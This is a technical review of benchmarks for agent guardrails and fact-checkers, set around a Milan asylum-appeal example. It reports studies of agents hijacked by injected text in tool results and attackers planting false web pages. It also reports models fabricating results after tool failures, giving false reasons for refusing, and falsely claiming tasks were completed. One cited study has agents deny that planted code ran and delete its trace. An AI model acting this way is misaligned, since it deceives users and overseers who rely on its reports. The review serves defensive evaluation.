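| Privacy leakage | The user's personal data, an access key or internal system data passed to a tool that doesn't need it |
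| Hallucination | A tool that does not exist; a made-up argument value; an argument nobody asked for; a tool description with a missing unit or format; a parameter with no stated type |
| Interface inconsistency | A call to an outdated version of a tool; a description that contradicts the tool's name or parameters |

The Milan email most resembles a leak of personal data, but it is harder to judge than the benchmark's cases because a legal aid office might well need a case number. Chen and colleagues avoided such disputes by putting the data into tools with no conceivable use for it, such as a weather service.

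In this benchmark, "hallucination" concerns the tool's specification and the user's request. None of the 12 risks involves a real web page with an outdated deadline, so a guardrail could score perfectly and still let every wrong deadline through.

### Scores on TraceSafe-Bench

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general language models and seven specialised guardrails. The general models were four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 14B, ToolACE-8B, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and two versions of Gemini Flash. The specialised guardrails were Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian, three sizes of Qwen3Guard, and services from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The proprietary general models were all smaller, cheaper versions, so the results don't show what the largest models could do.

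In two of the tests, the guardrail answered only "safe" or "unsafe", first without definitions and then with a list of the risks. Some guardrails could not take both tests. The table shows selected results, in percent.

| Guardrail | Harmful traces flagged, no list | False alarm rate, no list | Harmful traces flagged, with list | False alarm rate, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 53 | 35 | 70 | 43 |
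| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 83 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 61 | 92 | 79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88 | 86 | 92 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 7 | 1 | 30 | 14 |
| Google Cloud | 91 | 80 | – | – |
| AWS Bedrock | – | – | 48 | 36 |

The percentages of harmful traces flagged are plain averages over the 12 risks. They differ from the averages Chen and colleagues report, which for most models appear to include the score on benign traces as a thirteenth category. Including that score raises the figure for Llama Guard 3 without the list from about 14% to 19%.

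Most general models flagged nearly every trace, while most specialised guardrails flagged almost none. The smallest Qwen3 model flagged every benign trace in the test without definitions. With safe and unsafe traces weighted equally, the best score in either test was about 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

According to the paper's abstract, general models were "consistently outperforming specialized safety guardrails", but that does not hold for these two tests. With the list of risks, for example, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 raised so few false alarms that both scored higher than the three larger Qwen3 models.

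Llama Guard 3 flagged every trace in which the agent leaked the user's personal data, but only 2% of those with a malicious instruction in a tool result. It might therefore stop the Milan email but miss the injected text that caused it.

In a third test, the guardrail had to choose between "benign" and the four areas of risk. Qwen3-14B did much better here, identifying the right area for 83% of harmful traces with a false alarm rate of 16%. Chen and colleagues conclude that more detailed categories help, but the four Qwen3 models account for most of the gain. They scored between 74% and 84% when benign and harmful traces count equally, while no other model passed 60%. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, found the right area for only about 10% of harmful traces.

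When the guardrail had to identify the exact risk, the best balanced score fell to 60%. In fewer than half of the errors, the guardrail mistook one risk for another. Guardrails labeled 67.6% of the traces with made-up argument values as benign, and 55.9% of those with an outdated tool. They did better on obvious faults, such as an access key in the arguments of a weather tool.

### What predicted a good score

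Size did not predict success within the Qwen3 family. Chen and colleagues looked for better predictors by comparing the models' results with their scores on other benchmarks. The strongest correlation, 0.80, was with a test of spotting unsupported statements in text generated from structured data. The correlation was 0.63 with a coding benchmark and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

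Their explanation is that a guard model has to parse the nested data in a trace before it can judge what the agent is doing. This is plausible, but the correlations come from a small group of models, several of them closely related.

The measure of success, the F1 score, is also a problem. It combines the share of harmful cases that a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are right. TraceSafe-Bench has roughly 12 harmful traces for every benign one, so if Chen and colleagues calculated F1 over the whole set, a guardrail that flagged every trace would score about 96%.

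They also found that accuracy was higher on traces of 15 or more steps than on traces of five, and did not fall as traces grew longer. They suggest that tool descriptions take up a smaller share of the input in a longer trace, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to pick out. If this holds more widely, cutting the history to save money could make a guard model less accurate.

### A judge that disagrees with itself

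Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested two small open-source judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on a simpler task. The judges received a user's request, the list of tools and one function call, and had to decide whether the call was relevant, used a tool that exists and had enough parameters. The 13,054 cases came from HammerBench, a dataset of correct and faulty calls.

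GLIDER had an F1 score of 0.38, and FlowJudge had 0.09. Adding three worked examples to FlowJudge's instructions raised its score to 0.50. Mozilla.ai ran this version three times and got the same F1 score each time, but the verdicts on individual calls often differed. Cohen's kappa between runs was about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

One correct call looked up a speeding record in Nanjing. In three runs, FlowJudge scored it one, two and then one out of two. According to the first explanation, the call had all the necessary parameters but lost a point for missing details.

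Neither judge was built for function calls, which is partly why Mozilla.ai chose them. Still, a developer who saw only the average score would not have known that the verdict on the Milan email could differ between runs.

The same article tested detectors of indirect prompt injection, and the format of the text made a large difference. One detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables. PIGuard caught 96% in emails and 94% in tables. The harmless examples were ordinary prompts from another dataset, so the test does not show how often PIGuard would flag a harmless email or table.

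### Agreement with human labels

A guard model's score is only as meaningful as the labels it is tested against. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, compared an automated judge with individual human annotators. AgentAuditor selects a representative sample of about a tenth of a labelled dataset and has a language model write an explanation for each label. For each new trace, it finds the three most similar cases in the sample and adds them, with their explanations, to the judge's instructions.

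AgentAuditor raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a judge from 81.2% to 96.1% on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent traces. Individual human annotators averaged 95.7%. On the security part of ASSEBench, the AgentAuditor team's own benchmark of 2,293 traces, AgentAuditor scored 93.2% and individual annotators averaged 94.3%.

Luo and colleagues call this human-level accuracy. It means the judge matched the benchmark's final labels about as often as one person did. AgentAuditor had labelled examples from the same dataset, though not the test cases, so some of the gain may come from learning how the dataset's annotators tended to decide. Going by the human figures, a single annotator differs from the final label in around one case in 20.

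Some of these disagreements have no obvious answer. The annotators marked ambiguous traces, and Luo and colleagues then labelled each of those by both a strict and a lenient standard. The Milan email could reasonably be marked ambiguous, since a strict annotator could call it unsafe because the user never asked for it, while a lenient one could call it a reasonable way to get help from an approved office.

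The choice between strict and lenient labels changed which model scored higher, even though the two sets cover the same traces and differ only on the ambiguous ones. Without AgentAuditor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 83.5% of traces by the strict labels and 74.1% by the lenient ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was right on 68.0% and 82.6%.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as "unsafe". *TRACE* (2026), a paper on the safety of long agent runs, notes that many tool-use benchmarks test whether a call obeys explicit constraints. Its own definition is broader and includes gradual drift from the user's intent. TraceSafe-Bench counts a call as unsafe if the tool's description lacks a parameter's type, which many people would call a documentation defect. A guardrail that passes such a call without having been given the list of risks may have read the trace correctly but applied a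 different definition.

Results vary between teams even when they test the same guard model on the same benchmark. Luo and colleagues report 77.5% accuracy for Llama Guard 3 on R-Judge, while Zheng and colleagues report 48.4%. Differences in how they formatted the traces might explain part of the gap. A developer who relied on one of these figures could misjudge whether the guardrail was worth using.

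### What a recording leaves out

In a recorded run, the agent does not react to the guardrail's verdict. After a block, a live Milan agent might ask the user for permission, remove the case number or try to send the same data with another tool. A false alarm might lead to one extra question or make the whole task fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Only trials with a guardrail acting on a running agent can measure these effects. Recorded runs also give the attacker no chance to adapt the injected text to the guardrail under test.

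Harmful cases are much more common in these benchmarks than in ordinary use. The miss rate and false alarm rate can still apply there if the cases are representative, but the share of flags that are correct will be much lower when harm is rare. The benign traces in TraceSafe-Bench come only from runs that went perfectly. Real agents retry, mistype and change course, and a guardrail might flag some of this harmless behavior.

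A trained guard model may do well because the test resembles its training data. Zheng and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates between the users' instructions in the training data and those in the benchmarks. Tool descriptions overlapped more, so they retrained an early version of StepGuard without the 186 examples whose tools most resembled those in the benchmarks. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, which suggests that the overlap in tools does not explain the results.

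This check would miss some subtler similarities. StepGuard's training data follow ATBench's classification of risks, and the two papers share several authors. An early version of StepGuard trained on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk was 74.9% accurate on the other six, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight. That is good evidence that the early version learned more than a list of known attacks, but the unfamiliar risks still came from the same benchmark.

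Better evidence comes from 100 traces that Zheng and colleagues took from an NVIDIA dataset and labelled by hand. StepGuard classified 82 correctly, AgentDoG 57 and TS-Guard 56. With so few traces, StepGuard's accuracy on similar cases could plausibly be between about 73% and 88%. Half of the traces contained an unsafe action, and StepGuard wrongly flagged 24% of the safe traces.

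## Tests of fact-checkers on claims and documents

Fact-checkers compare what a language model wrote with documents and report which statements the documents support. They are meant to catch errors such as a wrong deadline, which TraceSafe-Bench does not cover. Researchers built several of the best-known fact-checkers to score models over thousands of statements. A guardrail has to judge a single answer to one person, and some of the published results are much weaker evidence of how well a fact-checker would do that.

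### Eight claims in one answer

Suppose the Milan agent replies: "You have 30 days from receiving the decision to appeal. A lawyer has to file the appeal with the civil court. The legal aid office by the station is free. It is open on Tuesdays and has a Farsi interpreter." A full fact-checking pipeline has five steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
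3. Retrieve evidence for it.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
5. Combine the verdicts.

Here is the result if the only evidence is the (invented) legal aid page.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the page contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person whose asylum claim Italy has rejected has 30 days to appeal | "30 days" | Supported |
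| The 30 days run from receipt of the decision | The same rule | Supported |
| A lawyer has to file the appeal | The same rule | Supported |
| The appeal goes to the civil court | The same rule | Supported |
| The legal aid office is by the station | An address on the station square | Supported |
| The office charges nothing | "Free advice" | Supported |
| The office is open on Tuesdays | No opening hours | Undecided |
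| The office has a Farsi interpreter | "Interpreters available" | Undecided |

A claim about the run itself, such as "I have emailed the office", would need the trace as evidence instead.

### Splitting and rewriting

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, write biographies of 183 people. Paid annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked the relevant ones against English Wikipedia. Splitting mattered because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's.

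Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. A careless split turns the correct rule "You have 30 days, unless you applied at the border" into "You have 30 days", which is false for readers who applied at the border. Other claims make no sense if an earlier one is false, such as the opening hours of an office that does not exist. Min and colleagues labeled such claims "irrelevant" but still counted them in the total, so these claims lowered the score just as unsupported ones did.

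A checker may not need to split sentences into facts to reach the right verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checkers on whole sentences and on the same sentences split into facts. With splitting, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and its cost roughly doubled, while the MiniCheck team's best model lost 1.4 points. Splitting is still useful in a guardrail because separate facts are easier to search for and, if only the deadline in a sentence is wrong, the guardrail must identify that error to correct it.

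In the same tests, rewriting with GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and average accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. But those datasets came with documents already matched to the claims. The MiniCheck team still expects rewriting to help with retrieval, which seems right, since a search for "you have 30 days" could return many unrelated documents.

In the Milan case, the first row of the table also lacks information that rewriting the agent's answer cannot supply, although the row looks complete. The limit in Italy depends on the procedure and on when the person applied, and the user mentioned neither.

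### Finding evidence

Some checkers skip retrieval and ask a language model whether a claim is true. When Min and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, it accepted 82.1% of InstructGPT's claims, nearly twice the share that annotators accepted. When it was also given Wikipedia passages, it accepted 47.6%.

*SAGE* (2025) found a similar pattern on AmbigQA, a set of short-answer questions. GPT-3.5 without search judged 81% of its own answers to be correct. With search it accepted 64%, close to its score of 0.63 against reference answers, although that score measures overlap in wording, so the match is only approximate. A model that makes a mistake when answering will often make it again when checking. (Some newer judges decide for themselves when to search, which adds another source of error.)

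SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), checks claims against Google results instead of a fixed source. According to *HalluLens* (2025), live search suits tests of whether a model's statements match the most current information. HalluLens uses static sources because it measures whether a model departs from its training data. Live search also makes a test harder to repeat, since the results may change between runs.

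SAFE reads only the snippets in Google's search results, not the full pages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives two examples of the problems this causes. In one, SAFE rejected a fact because the snippets lacked the context needed to confirm it. In the other, SAFE sent five queries about the film *City of God*, got back repetitive and misleading snippets, and concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations. A rival checker, BAFE, sent one query, processed the top five results more carefully and got it right. BAFE's developers hand-picked these cases, but they also report that BAFE agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

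The choice of source seems to matter less on well-covered topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with Wikipedia to save money. Across answers, its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. Wikipedia may have no article on more obscure subjects, such as a small legal aid office in Milan.

Retrieval also takes time. *MiniCheck* calculates that checking one of Min and colleagues' biographies of 110 to 150 words against five documents per fact takes 130 to 205 comparisons. A developer scoring a model can run these comparisons overnight, but a guardrail would have to run them while the user waits.

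### Judging a claim against a document

MiniCheck is a family of small models for the fourth step. Each model takes a document and a claim and predicts whether the document supports the claim. The best one has 770 million parameters.

To train it, the team needed unsupported claims that were hard to spot. They had GPT-4 write two sentences that establish a fact only when combined, then one document containing both sentences and another leaving one out. The second document looks much the same but doesn't support the fact. For the Milan office, the two sentences might be "The Tuesday clinic has two interpreters" and "Both interpreters at the Tuesday clinic speak Farsi". Without the Farsi sentence, the document still mentions interpreters but doesn't support the claim that one speaks Farsi. Another method started from real documents and removed sentences.

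The team tested the MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. Scores are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The best MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% and GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

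The low cost is attractive for a guardrail, but an average of 74.7% means that the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to about 51 percentage points. If the two rates were equal, the checker would pass one in four unsupported claims and flag one in four supported ones. Scores also vary widely across the benchmark. On ExpertQA, where experts wrote the questions, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and no model scored above 60.0%. A question about asylum appeals is probably more like the ExpertQA questions than the news summaries elsewhere in the benchmark.

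Three of MiniCheck's design choices matter for the Milan agent:

- The output is either "supported" or "unsupported", so a claim that the page contradicts gets the same verdict as one that the page never mentions.
- The checker compares a claim with one document at a time, and one supporting document is enough.
- The training data are all in English, while the user reads Farsi and the law is in Italian.

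Microsoft Foundry and NeMo Guardrails offer checking claims against documents as a product feature. A developer who relies on such a check needs to know its miss rate and false alarm rate on documents like their own.

### Combining the verdicts

Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked. A model can raise it by writing less, since an answer with one safe claim has a precision of 1. SAFE therefore comes with a measure called F1@K, which adds a form of recall. *K* is the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. For the Milan answer with K = 10:

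```
precision = supported / checked      = 6 / 8            = 0.75
recall@K  = min(1, supported / K)    = min(1, 6 / 10)   = 0.60
F1@K      = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
          = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35                      ≈ 0.67
```

This recall counts supported claims without comparing them with a list of what the user needed to know. If the agent added four true but useless claims about Milan, 10 of 12 claims would have support, and recall would rise to 1 and F1@10 to about 0.91, but the user would be no better informed.

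The choice of K makes a large difference. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. Those two averages imply a recall of about 61%, or roughly 39 supported facts per answer, which seems a lot for a user with a simple question. *FactAlign* describes how SAFE's procedure also asks the model for as many details and examples as possible. The measure therefore rewards a style that would be tiresome in a legal aid chat.

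Both measures also count every claim equally. Six of the eight claims in the Milan answer have support, so its precision is 0.75 whether or not the page's deadline is right. An error in the office's opening hours might lead to a wasted tram ride, while an error in the deadline could make the user lose the appeal.

A guardrail could instead block the answer if any claim fails, but false alarms then become more likely as the number of claims grows. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it would flag a fully supported answer with eight claims about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), and one with 30 claims about 79% of the time. A more practical rule would block the answer only when one of the few claims that could do serious harm fails, and add a warning to any other claim that fails, but somebody has to decide which claims could do serious harm.

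### An error rate below 2%

Human annotation cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they automated it. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a retriever finds Wikipedia passages, and a language model labels each fact as true or false. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%.

This error rate is the difference between the share of facts that the checker accepts and the share that the annotators accepted. A checker that wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others therefore has an error rate of zero.

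Among the paper's baselines, labelling facts at random gave an error of 7.5 points on InstructGPT's biographies, because random labels mark about 50% of facts as supported and the true share was 42.5%. A small Llama model with Wikipedia passages did worse, at 14.1 points. The team then added a second test, which hides each word of a fact in turn and estimates how likely that word is. Accepting only facts that passed both tests cut the error to 1.4 points. ChatGPT with retrieval judged individual facts better than the Llama model, but its error was 5.1 points because most of its mistakes went in the same direction.

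Keeping the error below 2% also requires choosing the right checker for each model. The combination was off by 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's biographies, while ChatGPT with retrieval was off by 0.8. Without human labels, a developer can't be sure which checker suits a new model. Min and colleagues recommend trying both, and acknowledge that the method makes mistakes in individual judgments. It worked well for ranking models, since the two checkers' scores for 13 sets of biographies had a correlation of 0.99.

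### The FACTS benchmarks

Google's FACTS benchmarks score models rather than guardrails, with separate measures of how well a model keeps to a document and how often it is right about the world. The first benchmark, FACTS Grounding, tests whether a long answer is grounded in a document supplied with the question and follows the user's instructions (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that it has 1,719 examples in fields that include law and medicine. Three language models from different companies judge each answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the initial results with 83.6%.

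*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) expanded this into four tests and gave the grounding test better judges, so scores on the two versions of the grounding test are not comparable. The three new tests cover questions about images, questions the model must answer from memory, and questions it can use a search tool to answer. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, keeps the rest private and runs the evaluations. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers for six of the 15 models.

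| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Groundedness and factual accuracy differ in practice. OpenAI's o3 was among the better models at answering with search but the second worst at keeping to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor with search but 5 points lower on grounding. A developer who chose a model for a groundedness check by its general accuracy could end up with one that does the check poorly.

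All 15 models scored higher with search than from memory, but the gap does not measure how much search helps. The two tests use different questions, and for the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that were difficult for a set of open-source models.

By 25 March 2026, a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had taken the lead on two of the tests. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists it at 85.6% on search and 78.9% on memory. Even with a search tool, it got about one answer in seven wrong.

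The automated judges also make mistakes. For the image test, Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with people who marked contradictions sentence by sentence. The judge missed about 22% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 18% of the cases without one. More than a third of its flags were wrong. Errors of that size may partly cancel out in a leaderboard average, but a guardrail with the same error rates would regularly block good answers.

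### Appeal deadlines in Italy since June 2026

Italy changed its asylum procedure on 12 June 2026 to implement the EU's new Pact on Migration and Asylum. The old rules still apply to anyone who applied before that date. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* (2026) covers both sets of rules.

| Situation | Applied before 12 June 2026 | Applied since |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 from abroad |
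| Held in a pre-removal detention centre | 15 days | No separate limit listed |
| Accelerated procedure | 7 days in some cases | 7 days |
| Border procedure | 7 days | 5 days, except for unaccompanied minors |

The new 7-day and 5-day limits are in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto-legge 12 giugno 2026, n. 100* (2026), the official text of the decree. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 7 agosto 2026, n. 145* (2026) converted the decree into law that August.

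Suppose an adult applied at the border in July 2026 and was refused under the border procedure. The agent finds a page from 2025 that gives a 7-day limit for border cases, and repeats that limit in its answer. The groundedness check passes the answer because it matches the page. The actual limit is 5 days, so a person who files on the sixth day is too late. The checker is correct by its own standard, and a human annotator given the same page would have chosen the same label.

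The 15-day figure in Mozilla.ai's test could have a similar origin. Fifteen days was the limit for people in detention centres under the old rules, and pages from that time still support it.

Using the most recent page does not solve the problem. An adult who applied at the border in May 2026 and receives a refusal in September still has 7 days. "5 days" could be grounded in an up-to-date page about the new rules and still be false for them, although following it would not make them late.

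A page's date can also mislead a checker. The Asylum Information Database last updated its page on 29 July 2026, but the report covers practice in 2025, so the old limits come first and the new ones appear several paragraphs later. A checker that retrieved only one passage from the page could find support for 30, 15, 7 or 5 days.

The decree is a better source, but a checker that compares a claim with one document at a time could not use it properly. The article with the 5-day limit relies on a paragraph of an EU regulation to define the cases it covers, so the checker would need both texts to tell whether the limit applies.

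For the user in Milan, "30 days" is right under either set of rules if they went through the ordinary procedure, but they haven't told the agent whether they did. The best verdict on the claim is therefore "undecided", and the best correction is to ask which procedure the decision letter mentions and when they applied. The user may well be able to answer those questions, which determine the deadline, even though they can't confirm the deadline itself.

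### Sources that disagree, copy each other or contain nothing

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that no parts of the source conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia, which come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, and they warn against using the method where sources often conflict. Even so, one of the 30 PerplexityAI errors they examined came from a Wikipedia article that contradicted itself about a film award.

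Search results on a law that has just changed will conflict far more often. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any document supports it, so with one page from 2025 and one from August 2026, it could accept both "7 days" and "5 days" for the same border case. A guardrail must at least detect the conflict. It could then rank the sources, for example by preferring the official gazette to a charity's website, but it would also have to determine which version of the law applies to the user.

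The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, mistakenly calls Italy's decree-law a "Legislative Decree", which is a different instrument in Italian law. A strict checker that relied on the agency's summary could flag a correct description of the measure as wrong.

Agreement between pages is weaker evidence if some were copied from others. Suppose each of five pages has a one in five chance of giving the wrong deadline. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If four were copied from the fifth, the chance is still one in five. Wang and colleagues observe in their survey of evidence tracing that research on attribution usually treats each source as given. Their scheme records when one item in an agent's run takes its content from another. It would not help much here, because the copying happened on the web before the run began, and the trace would show five separate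 pages.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting a false page. If the checker accepts a claim that a single document supports, it only has to retrieve that one page, and a guardrail that uses the same search engine as the agent will probably retrieve the page that misled the agent. Requiring several sources makes the attack harder, but the attacker can publish several pages. For a consequential claim, like the address to which the agent sends a case file, it is safer to require a source that outsiders can't edit, such as an official register.

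Citations also give little assurance that an answer's claims are supported. In Min and colleagues' study, PerplexityAI cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

When the search finds nothing about a claim, FActScore labels it "not supported", the same label it gives to a claim that Wikipedia contradicts. Of the 30 errors that Min and colleagues examined, 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Seven could be identified only by reading a whole page, often because the page did not mention something that it should have. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically made because the annotators had not found the information on the person's own page. In one of these cases, a different Wikipedia article confirmed the fact.

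An empty search counts more against a claim when the search was more likely to succeed if the claim were true. An actor's page that omits a famous film is good evidence that the actor wasn't in it. If a directory lists only the Milan office's name and address, the lack of any mention of Farsi is almost no evidence against the claim. If the office's own website lists its languages and Farsi is missing, the agent should probably withdraw the claim. A guardrail that marks the claim "unsupported" in both the directory and website cases misses this difference. In the directory case, it would be better to let the agent give the office's details and add that it could not confirm the Farsi interpreter.

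## Checking an agent's report against its own record

Suppose the Milan agent ends its run with this message: "The legal aid page gives you 30 days to appeal. I emailed the office your case number, and they can see you on Tuesday." A fact-checker could search the web for the deadline, but it would need the agent's trace to check the claims about the email and the appointment.

Some of the errors in such a message begin with a bad tool call, and others appear only when the agent writes its report.

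| Failure | Example in the Milan run | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that does not exist | The agent calls `book_appointment`, which the harness doesn't offer | The list of registered tools |
| An invented argument | The user never gave a case number, so the agent makes one up | The user's messages and earlier tool results |
| An invented result | The page fails to load, and the agent reports "30 days" anyway | The tool result |
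| A false report of completion | The mail server rejects the email, and the agent reports that it went out | The result of the call and the server's own log |
| A real citation that does not support its sentence | The agent cites the page for a Farsi interpreter, but the page only mentions "interpreters" | The passage on the page |

The first failure is the easiest to stop. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that rejects any call whose name or parameter types don't match a registered tool. The check would stop a call to `book_appointment`, but it would miss an invented case number of the right type.

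Calls of both kinds occur in practice. *StateMirror* (2026) screened 80,036 public runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls. It checked only calls that failed when they ran or that the harness rejected. This would miss invented arguments that caused no error, so the true number is probably higher.

### Matching the message to the trace

A guardrail can check the Milan message in four steps:

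1. Match each action that the agent reports to a logged call.
2. Compare names, dates and figures with the tool results.
3. Follow each cited claim back to the passage it came from.
4. Confirm any change from a source that the agent does not control.

For the email, the comparison might look like this:

```
claim          "I emailed the office your case number"
matching call  send_email(to = office, body = name, phone, case number)
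executed       true
ok             false    (the mail server rejected the address)
server log     no message delivered to the office
verdict        contradicted
```

The two middle fields follow *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which distinguishes calls that a parameter check rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed. A guardrail that only checked whether the agent had called the email tool would find a call here and accept the claim.

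*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes how to do the first two steps without a language model as judge. The software that runs the tools writes a signed receipt for each call, and an adapter for each tool extracts facts such as sender names, prices and dates from the result. If the agent reports five search results and the receipt records three, the check finds the mismatch. It also finds claims that cite nonexistent receipts. Finally, it finds receipts the agent never mentions, so it would catch an agent that emailed the user's file without reporting it.

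For the third step, *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties a claim to a source with a hash of the document (a short code that changes if the document does), the position of the passage and an exact quotation. This proves that the page contained the words "interpreters available". Deciding whether those words support a claim about Farsi still takes judgement, with all the problems that fact-checkers have.

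The fourth step guards against errors in the agent's report and in the files it leaves behind. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a planted file had the same name as a software module, so a program that loaded the module ran the planted code. Agents mentioned the security problem in thirteen final reports, and in three of those they denied that the code had run. Independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those three trials. The final state of the folder was also unreliable, because in one trial the agent deleted the marker file that the code had created. For the same reason, the mail server's log is better evidence that an email was sent than a "sent" folder that the agent can edit.

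### Recording where a claim came from

An ordinary log lists events in order but, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), often leaves out which source supports which claim. In their survey of 71 works on evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues propose storing a run as a graph instead. The graph contains items such as pages, tool calls and claims, connected by nine types of link.

| Types of link | Example in the Milan run | How to establish the link |
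|---|---|---|
| Support, contradict, invalidate | The page's "30 days" supports the stated deadline | Compare the two texts; for "invalidate", also consider authority and dates |
| Derive | The agent's Farsi summary derives from an Italian page | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Trigger, depend on | The email's recipient depends on the page | Usually, rerun the step without the page and see whether the recipient changes |
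| Use, generate, update | The search generated five links | Usually, read the log |

The graph also records whether each link was logged by the harness as it happened, inferred later by a person or model, or declared by the agent. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, and these include citations in the agent's answer and explanations in its written reasoning. A model can cite a passage it did not use, so a guardrail that accepts the agent's citations as evidence is relying on the agent to check itself.

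No system in the survey is reported to protect its traces against later changes. *Epistemic Guard* aims to fill this gap with signed receipts, which a separate process writes so that the agent cannot forge them. The survey also found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance, so there is little evidence about how well these graphs would work as a whole.

### Invented results after a tool fails

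Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when a tool gives it nothing usable in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a question asking for the balance of a particular bank account. The model had to call a tool, and the tool always failed.

If the tool returned `#Zx!!` as the balance, an honest answer was to report that the account service had returned an unreadable value. Sethi and colleagues counted two kinds of answer as dishonest. In a fabrication, the model invented a balance such as $4,182.30 or presented `#Zx!!` as the real balance. In an unfaithful refusal, it gave a false reason for not answering, such as having no access to account balances.

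Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly on 14.1% of the 688 questions that the tool's description covered. The rate varied greatly by type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
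| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The model was honest whenever the tool reported its own failure. The 14.1% is an average over eight equally common failures, so a developer's rate would depend on how their tools usually fail. The figure for redacted values may overstate the problem, because it can include answers that gave "[REDACTED]" as the balance, which would mislead a user much less than an invented sum.

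Adding an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before the answer cut the rate to 0.9%. A guardrail can read this line with a simple text search. When the model left the line out, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so a missing line is also a warning. But every tool result in the test was unusable, so the test could not measure how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result.

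Blocking every answer without a status line could also stop too many runs. In a test of agents that had to report their progress, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that a gate ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. Sethi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having the software around the tool detect an unusable result and change its status to "error". This would not depend on the model following instructions.

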